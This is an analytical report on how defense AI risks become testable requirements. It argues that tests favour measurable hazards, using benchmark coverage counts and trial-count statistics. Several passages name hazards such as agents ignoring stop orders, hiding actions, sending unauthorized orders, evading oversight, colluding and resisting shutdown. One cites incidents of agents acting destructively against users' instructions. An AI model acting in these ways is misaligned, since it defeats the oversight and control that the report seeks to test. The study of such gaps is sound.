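# Measurability bias when AI risk is translated into testable requirements

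## How an AI risk becomes a test requirement

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence much as they buy radios and aircraft. They specify what the system must do, testers run it under planned conditions to judge whether it does, and an official decides whether to accept it. The testing stage is called test and evaluation. Defense establishments have used the same process for AI risks, turning a concern such as "the targeting software may pick out the wrong people" into a quantity to measure, a value it must reach, and a trial.

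Some concerns are easy to turn into test requirements because engineers already measure them, such as an image classifier's accuracy, its robustness to tampered inputs, and the differences in its error rates between groups of people. There are no equally accepted measures for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, an insider using AI to take power they have no right to, or several automated systems driving one another into a crisis. If the process favors risks with accepted measures, a tendency called measurability bias, hazards like these may get less attention than their likely harm warrants. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, is a good place to look for this bias because it publishes its rules for testing AI.

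### Who writes the requirement, who tests and who accepts

In defense acquisition, a requirement is a written statement of something a system must do or withstand, ideally precise enough for a tester to check whether it does. The most important requirements are called key performance parameters. Each usually has a threshold, the minimum the buyer will accept, and an objective, the value the buyer would like. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of AI testing for the Air Force, explains that a test master plan includes these thresholds and objectives, along with the evaluation criteria and the points at which officials decide whether the program continues.

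Until 2025, a joint Pentagon process led by a council of senior officers validated the services' requirements. It also imposed four parameters on programs: force protection, survivability, sustainment and energy. The Department of Defense's developmental test office reviewed the four in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and expected AI to change little in most of them. Anything specific to AI has to go into the requirements written for the particular system, so someone on the program has to think of it. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered an end to the joint process, returning the job of setting requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

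The program manager, who holds the budget and the schedule, also charters a test team under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The team is made up of testers, users, safety officers, intelligence staff and AI specialists. Before writing the master plan, it has to check that every requirement is "measurable, testable, justifiable, achievable" and relevant to the system's intended mission. Some job titles in the 2024 rules are already out of date because reforms in November 2025 replaced program offices with portfolio managers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

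Developmental testers work while engineers are still building the system, and check components, software and the assembled product against the technical specification and the contract. Operational testers, who belong to a separate agency, check whether representative troops can carry out a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. Engineers rework a system that fails developmental testing. A system that fails operational testing returns to the developmental testers, and one that passes can go to units in the field. The National Academies committee thought that this sequence had worked well for some 70 years but fails for AI, because developers keep retraining a model after units have received it and development has no clear end.

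The milestone decision authority, not the testers, makes acceptance decisions. This official decides at set points whether a program may proceed. For programs on a central oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans and reports independently to the Secretary, Congress and the milestone decision authority. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, makes the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office responsible for issuing guidance on what counts as a requirement, and as testable, for AI systems that must follow the department's ethical principles. On paper, this gives the office a good deal of say over which concerns can become test requirements.

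### The 2020 principles and the case for testing

The Secretary of Defense set out five ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of February 21, 2020, and his successor's deputy issued instructions for implementing them in May 2021. The principles are:

- Responsible: people use judgment and care, and answer for how they build and use AI.
- Equitable: the AI is fair and operates without bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, its data and the way developers built it.
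- Reliable: the AI has well-defined uses and is safe, secure and effective within them.
- Governable: the AI does its job, and people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and switch it off if it misbehaves.

Around the same time, several outside bodies began to argue that testing was the way to make military AI trustworthy, and they worried that there would be too little of it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in March 2021 that "justified confidence" in AI would require an entirely new type of testing. The National Academies committee endorsed its call for a framework of test, evaluation, verification and validation in every service. Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. By 2025 the requests had become more specific. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington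 think tank CNAS, recommends that the offices in charge of responsible-AI policy work with engineers to develop testable metrics for the principles. At its launch, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that competition with China could cut testing short, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

### What a testable requirement buys

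Officials had practical reasons for wanting numbers. If a contract requires software to find 95 percent of the vehicles in a stated set of images, the buyer can reject a product that finds fewer. A requirement that the software be "reliable" gives the buyer little basis for rejecting anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for benchmarks (shared tasks with common scoring) in large part because they let an agency compare bidders. The Department of Defense wants operational test planning to start alongside the acquisition strategy so that it can shape both requirements and contracts. Early planning is important for AI because a tester may need the training data, or instruments that record how the software reached a decision, and is unlikely to get either unless the contract requires it.

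In March 2024, Georgetown University researchers Burtell and Toner used drinking water to explain the problem in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, which is about government purchasing in general. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the previous October, and his budget office had published draft guidance on which systems agencies should and should not buy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the argument does not depend on it. One earlier bad purchase, an automated system in Michigan, wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015.

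Everyone agrees that water should be safe to drink, but a regulator also needs to know what might make it unsafe, how to test for it, and what test results are acceptable. Researchers and engineers took decades to answer those questions. The Environmental Protection Agency now keeps a long list of contaminants, each with detection methods and a permitted concentration.

Burtell and Toner found that methods for measuring and addressing AI risks were patchy. Researchers could often detect that a system would fail in unfamiliar conditions, such as a self-driving car in its first rainstorm, but could not fix the problem. For bias, they had many methods but no guidance on which to trust. They had almost no way to measure a chatbot's power to persuade its users. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on persuasion, which shows that a hazard can lack a measure one year and have one soon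 after. Funding partly explains these gaps. In early 2024, Senate appropriators were proposing $10 million for the new US AI Safety Institute, while its British counterpart had a promise of £100 million a year.

### From stated risk to acceptance decision

The questions about water are the middle steps of a longer process. Before anyone can list contaminants, an institution has to decide that something is a concern, and after the laboratory reports its results, an official has to decide what to do. For AI in defense, the full process has six steps. The example in the table, including its numbers, is invented.

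| Link | What somebody has to decide | Example: an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Which harm worries the institution | The drone may act against its commander's intent |
| Hazard | Which condition or behavior could lead to that harm | It continues an attack after the operator orders it to stop |
| Measure | Which quantity will stand for the hazard | Seconds from the stop order to disengagement |
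| Pass mark | Which value is good enough | Under two seconds in at least 99 of 100 attempts |
| Trial | Where, how often and in what conditions to test | 100 stop orders over a desert range with a clear radio link |
| Acceptance decision | Whether to field the drone, given the results | Approval after 99 successes |

Each step in the table is reasonable, but together they leave out much of the original risk. "Acts against its commander's intent" covers a drone that misreads its orders, a crew that approves each recommendation by reflex, and a software update that changes behavior between the test and the mission. Of the failures this phrase covers, the program kept only the failure to stop. Every program has to choose, and the choice does little harm as long as someone keeps a list of what was left out. Without that list, people working on later steps cannot tell that anything is missing.

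Seconds to disengagement is a fair measure of the machine but a poor measure of the crew, who must first notice that something is wrong. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that human monitoring has to work under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. The general problem is one of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. The guidebook also criticizes requirements of the form "detects targets as well as humans" because they don't specify whether the comparison is with the best human or the average one, or with peak or typical performance.

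Pass marks also lose information, especially when the quantity measured is an average. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images correctly except for the 100 that show ambulances, which it labels as armored vehicles. Its accuracy is still 99 percent. The department's testers, aware of this problem, recommend measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and probably by different methods, with testers deliberately searching for failures in the worst case.

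The trial further narrows what is measured. Conventional test design picks a spread of conditions and interpolates between them, assuming that performance changes smoothly from one to the next. Machine-learning systems often violate that assumption because a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and the guidebook concludes that conventional methods tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are. In the example, the buyer learns very little about how the system behaves under jamming from a hundred stop orders sent over a clear radio link.

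In the last step, officials weigh the test results against cost, delay and the state of the world. The results rarely settle the decision, nor should they. When the Pentagon's operational test director (DOT&E) signed the report on the F-35 fighter in early 2024, DOT&E said it informed the decision on full-rate production, which was left to others. But a hazard with no measure produces no result to report, and a busy official can easily take its absence from the report as good news.

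### Measurability bias and what resembles it

Measurability bias means giving a hazard less weight than its likely harm warrants because no agreed measure of it exists. Showing that this has happened requires an estimate of the harm and some reason to think the hazard would have been given more weight if a measure had existed. A missing test is not evidence of either. When nobody can measure the hazard, the estimate of harm will be a judgment, often a disputed one.

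The Department of Defense left reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a goal) and generative AI out of its manual on operational testing until procedures for them "mature." The omission does not exempt any weapon from trials, because the general instruction on operational testing still applies. But systems that use these techniques went without AI-specific test procedures because the methods were not ready.

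Three groups of hazards look most exposed. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. The drone that keeps attacking after the stop order is a small instance. Strategic misuse means deliberate use of AI by a state, group or insider to cause large-scale harm or gain illegitimate power. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) set out to give some three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading commercial models. One of them, with valid credentials, could use a model to compile files on the government's political opponents. The model would be working as designed, and better accuracy would make matters worse. Systemic effects arise when many systems, users or states interact, so testing one system alone does not reveal them. The National Academies committee had these in mind when it asked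 testers to account for cascading effects among AI systems spread across weapons, command networks and cyber networks. For instance, one system might mislabel a radar track, and a second might recommend a response before anyone has checked the first system's output.

A gap in the tests for any of these hazards may exist because leaders deliberately ranked the hazard low, rather than because it was hard to measure. In the January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention ethical use. One may think the policy reckless, but Hegseth named the risk of imperfect alignment and ranked it below the risk of moving too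 slowly, so he did not overlook it for lack of a metric.

The same memorandum is also evidence against the simplest version of the measurability thesis, that only measurable things become requirements. Hegseth made benchmarks for "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models before those benchmarks existed, and gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days to establish them. Mark Dalton, a technology policy director, objected in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* that objectivity is far harder to define and measure than the directive suggests, and questioned what it would mean in an assessment of an adversary's intentions. Principles that are easier to measure could also be left out. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook named only four ethical principles and omitted "equitable" without explanation, although fairness has more metrics than most of the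 others.

Some hazards are outside the tester's responsibility. The department's test office states in the guidebook that accountability for the use of AI systems "is not a T&E function." That seems right, because whether a commander is held accountable for a strike depends on law and the chain of command, and no test of the software could settle it. Someone should still check whether another office has taken on that responsibility.

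Officials may also address a hazard without a test. Under the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, a review panel examines an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The panel verifies, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. This verification is partly a judgment about the design, so its absence from a table of test scores does not show how seriously the panel took it.

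To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to find the step at which the hazard was dropped and the reason people gave at the time. The case for measurability bias is strongest where officials called a hazard serious, had the authority to test for it, did not assign it to anyone else, and dropped it when choosing a measure. Even then, the testing approach may have caused the gap or may only have failed to close one that already existed.

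## Listing the hazards and counting which ones existing tests cover

To find out which hazards a set of tests misses, a reviewer needs a list of hazards written without reference to the tests. Suppose a program office instead starts with the tools it already has, which test accuracy, robustness and bias. It lists the three hazards these tools address, runs the tests, and reports that it has covered every hazard on its list. That report would be accurate even if the list omitted the system's most dangerous failure.

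The way a hazard is worded can also introduce measurability bias. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system, such as the share of supply orders with the right quantity. A criterion is the limit the attribute must stay within. A hazard arises when an attribute goes outside its limit in a way that could harm people. These definitions work well once testing begins, but taken literally, they would keep a hazard off the list until somebody found an observable property for it. It is safer to describe the hazard in plain words and leave the measure blank.

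### Starting from losses or from a published taxonomy

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called systems-theoretic process analysis for finding hazards in complex systems. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because the components, the people and the organization interact badly. Analysts using the method therefore start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause them.

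In a hypothetical example, a military staff uses a language-model agent to draft supply orders. An agent is a model that can use software tools to act, as well as produce text. This one reads stock reports, the operations calendar, and emails from units and suppliers, then drafts orders for fuel, spare parts and rations. It is not authorized to send them. An officer approves each draft, and an ordering system sends it to a depot or a supplier. Many other staffs use the same underlying model.

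The first losses to list are that a unit could run out of something during an operation, an adversary could learn where the unit is going, or supplies could reach someone not entitled to them. The staff could also lose control over what it orders.

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what: the officer directs the agent, the agent writes to the ordering system, and stock reports flow back. For every action in the diagram, they ask what would happen if it did not occur when needed, occurred when it should not, came too early or too late, or stopped too soon or went on too long. For "draft a fuel order," the answers include a missing order before a convoy leaves, an order nobody authorized, an order that arrives after the convoy has gone, and weekly reorders for an operation the commander has cancelled. They ask the same questions about the officer's "approve" action, and one answer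 is that the officer approves drafts without reading them. Leveson's method calls these unsafe control actions and reserves "hazard" for dangerous states of the whole system, but a tester's list should include both.

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. Their answers depend heavily on what they know. A logistics officer will think of a wrong part number but may never have heard of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

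*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent risks into ten categories: direct misuse, prompt injection, tool errors, misaligned goals, interactions among agents, memory, the surrounding environment, autonomy and control, privacy, and robustness. This taxonomy helps with listing hazards because it includes some that few staff officers would think of. One example, in the memory category, occurs when an agent's history grows too long for the model to hold. Software condenses the history, and the summary can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting," even with no attacker involved. Li and colleagues cite incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit instructions.

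Taxonomies have gaps too, because their writers have no particular system in mind. None of the ten categories quite describes a hundred staffs relying on one model and making the same mistake in the same week. The category for interactions among agents comes closest, but these agents never interact. Analysts who start from the loss "units run out of fuel" have a better chance of finding this hazard. It is therefore sensible to work from losses first, then use a taxonomy to check for missing hazards.

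Doing both for the supply-order agent might produce the list below. A "ready test" is one that observes the hazard itself and that either has been published or could be put together by the staff from their own records.

| No. | Hazard (invented example) | Ready test? | What a tester could use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders the wrong item or quantity | Yes | Past orders that experienced staff have checked |
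| 2 | Regularly gives some units less than they need | Yes | Error rates compared between units |
| 3 | Follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's email | Yes | Published prompt-injection benchmarks |
| 4 | Reveals a unit's location or plans to a supplier | Partly | Privacy benchmarks, mostly mixed with tests of other risks |
| 5 | Acts on a stock level that it made up | Partly | Question sets on false statements, with no action to take |
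| 6 | Loses a standing rule when software condenses its history | No | Nothing published |
| 7 | Sends an order it had authority only to draft | Partly | Benchmarks with rules on permitted actions, set in other workplaces |
| 8 | Hides an action from the staff, or carries on after a stop order | Partly | Benchmarks of sabotage and shutdown resistance, in simulated settings |
| 9 | Officers approve its drafts without reading them | Partly | User studies of how often people accept a system's suggestions |
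| 10 | An authorized user diverts supplies through plausible orders | No | Misuse benchmarks, which mostly use openly harmful requests |
| 11 | Many staffs rely on one model and make the same mistake at once | No | Nothing that tests a single staff's agent |

The marks are judgments, and another analyst might change a few. Hazard 7 could become a "yes" if the staff built its own simulated ordering system and watched whether the agent pressed "send." Hazard 10 is harder to change to a "yes" because an order for 200 tires looks the same whether the tires go to the motor pool or to the user's cousin, and a tester who reads only the request and the reply can't tell which.

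### Three ways to count

Three of the eleven hazards (27 percent) have a ready test. Including partial tests raises coverage to eight of eleven (73 percent). Both figures are correct, but a summary that gives only one will mislead some readers.

The length of the list also affects the result. An analyst could split hazard 1 into wrong item, wrong quantity and wrong address, all easy to test. Coverage by ready tests would then rise from 27 to 38 percent (five of thirteen) without anyone running a new test. Engineers tend to divide familiar failures finely and group unfamiliar ones together, so the error will usually overstate the program's coverage.

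Another method is to count test items instead of hazards. If the staff checks 10,000 drafts for wrong quantities and runs 200 trials for everything else, 98 percent of its items concern hazard 1. That percentage measures where the effort went. The distribution can be very uneven even when every hazard has some test, and thousands of near-identical questions can make a hazard seem better tested than it is.

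These counts don't reflect severity. A wrong quantity of printer paper and a fuel shortage across an entire theater each take up one row. Most benchmarks have the same weakness. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 and found only two that weight failures by severity. Until people agree on weights, a decision-maker learns more from the marked list than from any percentage calculated from it.

### Bench-2-CoP and the European list of risks

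The largest count of this sort used a list from European law. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to reduce "systemic risks." The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, but armed forces buy many of the same models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, names four such risks, which Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, summarize roughly as follows:

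- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model enables an attack or an accident with such materials.
- Cyber offense: a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of people making high-stakes decisions.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

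"Systemic" here refers to the scale of the harm, whereas systemic effects come from interaction.

The code also lists characteristics of a model that could contribute to these risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in well-known test sets address each of 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do). To choose the sets, they listed 23 benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They dropped those that measured only coding or mathematics, kept five, and added a newer one that the documents did not mention.

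The material totaled 194,955 questions. More than half came from MMLU, which has 115,700 exam questions in 57 subjects. BBQ has 58,492 questions on social bias, CommonsenseQA has 10,962 on everyday reasoning, and Big Bench Hard has 6,511 on tasks that earlier models found difficult. Humanity's Last Exam, the addition, has 2,500 questions written by experts, and TruthfulQA has 790 designed to draw out common falsehoods.

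There were too many questions to label by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model and checked its labels against people's. Five researchers labeled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each set, and at least two of them independently labeled about a fifth of the sample. Three models then labeled the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the researchers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa is 0 when two labelers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they agree completely. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled the whole collection, and could give a question several labels or none.

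Prandi and colleagues calculated each category's share of the questions in each of the six sets, then averaged those shares, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. On average, 61.6 percent of a set's questions concerned hallucination, where a model states something false as fact. Unreliable performance accounted for 31.2 percent and discriminatory bias for 17.2 percent. The labels overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

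Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or failed coordination with them. Autonomy had five questions out of nearly 200,000, power-seeking 15, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities 17, and offensive cyber capabilities 31. Counted by category, coverage would still be 17 out of 22, or 77 percent, because even five questions are enough for autonomy to count as covered.

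The code does not specify which characteristics belong to which of the four risks, so Prandi and colleagues had their own experts match them and then added up the questions.

| Systemic risk | Questions attributed to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the capability most directly involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
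| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these weapons |
| Cyber offense | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

### How much of the result survives

The 88.2 percent reported for harmful manipulation overstates how well existing tests cover it. Nearly 94 percent of the questions behind that figure come from the hallucination and bias categories, which were included because a manipulator could use falsehoods and stereotypes. That may be true, but a model that misremembers a fact has not shown that it can manipulate people. A question with both labels is also counted twice. If only the 642 questions about manipulation are counted, the share is 0.3 percent, about the same as for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation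 and stereotyping. Their figures give no reason to think it is equipped to measure manipulation, so the gap is wider than they claim.

The hallucination figure is inflated in a similar way. More than 80 percent of the questions with that label come from MMLU, a set of exam questions that a model might simply get wrong. The labeling instructions counted a question as testing a characteristic if a correct answer would necessarily demonstrate it, and under that rule almost any factual question tests hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes ignorance with fabrication. Only 738 of the labeled questions come from TruthfulQA, which was built to provoke falsehoods. The 61.6 percent therefore reflects the large supply of exam questions more than any decision to prioritize hallucination.

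The classifier labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It also gave the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 questions and the unreliability label to 1,855. The classifier may have attached the same labels to the same difficult academic questions, which seems more likely than Prandi and colleagues' interpretation that the exam's designers gave harmful use high priority. Only 30 of the 597 hand-labeled questions came from this exam, and the published agreement scores are not broken down by question set or category, so the comparison with hand labels could easily have missed this problem. Questions from the exam also make up more than half of the total for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

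The zeros for evading oversight and self-replication are more believable, because an exam question gives a model no supervisor to deceive and no server to copy itself to. Almost any collection of such questions would score zero, or close to it, on both. The check on the classifier adds little support. The classifier found about three-quarters of the capability labels that the researchers had assigned, but the sample of 597 questions may not have included any on evading oversight. If it didn't, nobody knows whether the classifier would recognize one.

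The result therefore depends heavily on which question sets were chosen. The collection contained no tests in which an agent acts in a simulated environment. It also contained no dedicated tests of dangerous capabilities, although the list of 23 included some from the biosecurity group SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to examine what developers routinely disclose, and that specialized evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo are often confidential and absent from standard public records. This is a fair defense of a narrower conclusion, that scores on the familiar public question sets are almost no evidence about loss of control, but that conclusion doesn't address whether better tests existed. A vendor who offers a military buyer MMLU and BBQ results as proof of safety has provided no information about hazards 7 and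 8 in the supply-order example.

### What other counts find

Benchmarks did exist for at least some of the empty categories. Between January and March 2026, Li and colleagues searched for benchmarks that test the safety of agents able to use tools, run code or act in an environment, and found 40, all published since April 2023. Six have autonomy and control as a primary focus, covering self-replication, avoiding oversight, covert sabotage, scheming, resisting shutdown and the inclination to use dangerous tools. Four of the six date from 2025, the same year as *Bench-2-CoP*. Another nine concern groups of agents, including several on collusion. None of the 40 tests automated AI research, but Li and colleagues left out pure capability tests, which is where one would look for such a benchmark.

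By contrast, no benchmark focuses primarily on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request and whether a small error early in a plan grows into a large one. Only seven touch on it. This fits poorly with the idea that hazards with ready metrics always crowd out loss of control. Robustness has well-established metrics for image classifiers, and rewording a request is one of the easiest tests to run, yet people who build agent benchmarks have paid more attention to shutdown resistance, so which hazards look neglected depends a good deal on whose tests are counted.

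The six benchmarks on autonomy are less mature than most of the others. Only one had been peer reviewed by early 2026, compared with five of the seven on memory. All six run in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and five report only unsafe behavior, so a model that refused every task would score well on them. The nine benchmarks for groups of agents also run in sandboxes, and none examines how one agent's error spreads through a working deployment. The first author assigned the categories alone, using language models to flag doubtful entries for a second look, so a difference of one or two benchmarks between categories means little.

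Even a "yes" in a coverage table may overstate what the tests can show. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement in how the benchmarks ranked them (a concordance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some disagreement is expected, because the benchmarks test different risks and ten of the twelve models scored zero on one of them. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had an attack success rate of 100 percent on AgentDojo and zero on InjecAgent. Staff who tested these models for hazard 3 with only one of the two would be alarmed or reassured depending on which they used, but would mark the hazard as covered either way.

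Fairness is the hazard with the most measures, as one would expect. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that claimed to assess one of eleven ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46 percent of the measures, transparency for 21, privacy for 14 and trust for 11, and the other seven principles shared the remaining tenth or so. The search covered only measures of ethical principles and ended in February 2024, before most agent benchmarks appeared, so its results cannot tell us how well loss of control is covered by comparison. They do include systemic effects, but all 205 measures linked to society-wide harm concerned either people's understanding of AI systems or the environment, and none concerned political, economic or cultural harm.

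Only 213 of the 791 measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. This makes the "yes" beside hazard 2 less reassuring for the supply-order agent. A tester can choose among dozens of formulas for comparing units, but is unlikely to find one for determining how large a shortfall in spare parts a remote outpost can tolerate.

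The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues described in September 2026, suggests that starting from the right list helps but doesn't solve the problem. They began with the code's four risks and used a database of published AI risks to connect each benchmark to a specific harm, and each harm to one of the four risks. They then tested 18 models on 1,188 items. The expanded dashboard shows eleven benchmarks under harmful manipulation, five under cyber offense, three under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and one under loss of control.

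That benchmark consists of forced-choice questions on whether the model wants power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. Emmerson and colleagues also pose the questions in reworded form and inside simulated deployments, but the evidence is still what a model says it would choose. For cyber offense, they run AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, without the tools it was designed for, so it measures whether a model agrees to help and not whether it could finish the job. They included only the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, so others may have existed beyond the single entry. They attribute the limits on coverage partly to the cost of evaluation, and interactive tests are probably more expensive to run on 18 models than multiple-choice questions.

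The dashboard shows a letter grade for each risk in a cell of the same size, whether the grade is based on one benchmark or eleven. Users can expand the row to see how many there are. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the site and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what a score represents, and ten said they understood what it does not represent.

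## Setting a pass mark and the number of trials

A "yes" in the supply-order table means only that a test exists. The staff still has to set a tolerable failure rate, define the population of conditions to sample from, and work out how many trials it would take to tell a system that meets the rate from one that doesn't.

The tolerable rate should depend on how bad the failure is and how often the system will have a chance to fail. Civil aviation rules require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure from just one of the critical systems on board. They add that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil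 ones, because preventing accidents competes with protecting against the enemy.

Suppose the supply-order agent drafts 200 orders a day (this and the agent's other numbers are invented). If it sends one draft in 1,000 without authority, which is hazard 7 in the table, the staff using it will have an unauthorized order every five days on average. At one in a million, a single staff would have one about every 14 years. But if 500 staffs run the same model, the force as a whole would have one about every ten days, so a pass mark that suits one staff could be far too lenient for the whole force.

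The staff also needs to know which conditions the agent will meet. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that test results from one environment do not predict reliability in another. Past orders from a peacetime garrison are a fair sample of next month's orders there, but no one has a sample of orders from a future war.

### The arithmetic that favors common failures

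Hazard 1, a wrong item or quantity, is a common failure. An officer reviews each draft, so the staff might tolerate errors in 5 percent of them. If the agent's true accuracy is p, the accuracy observed in n independent trials will vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95 percent of results will fall within 1.96 standard deviations. To estimate an accuracy near 95 percent to within two percentage points, the staff sets 1.96 standard deviations equal to 0.02 and solves for n:

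n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

The agent drafts that many orders in less than three days.

Hazard 7 needs a different calculation because the staff hopes never to see it. Let f be the highest failure rate the staff will tolerate. A system with that rate gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − f, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The staff wants enough trials that a system this bad would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean run:

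(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so about 3/f clean trials are needed. Equivalently, n clean trials give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 200 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
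| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 41 years |

To show by observation alone that an event happens less often than once in ten years, one has to watch for about thirty years without seeing it.

The table gives the minimum number of trials, assuming no failures. If the agent fails once, the staff needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. Even a good system can fail the test. An agent with a true rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. A vendor's claim means little unless it states the confidence level, because at 50 percent confidence, 693 clean trials would be enough to claim a rate below one in 1,000. The armed drone described earlier passed after stopping 99 times out of 100, but at the usual 95 percent confidence, it could still ignore nearly 5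 percent of stop orders.

With a budget of 500 trials, the staff can measure hazard 1 to within about two points. For hazard 7, even 500 trials with no unauthorized orders would still be consistent with a rate of one in 167, or more than one a day. Hazard 7 has a clear measure, since the agent either sent the order or didn't, but it is hard to test because the tolerable rate is so low.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

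In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy could expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would fall to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

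They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs. For one program, this implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A staff that wants a second language model to check the first one's orders should expect the same difficulty, because both models may have learned from much of the same text.

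Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. A tester who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another t hours. Reaching even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of testing. Prior knowledge can substitute for testing, but a tester who wants even odds on a million hours after a thousand-hour test must essentially have believed before the test that the program would last that long.

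Aviation's billion-hour requirement excluded software faults. A certification committee had concluded that no available method could establish such a rate for software with enough confidence, so it wrote guidelines on good practice instead.

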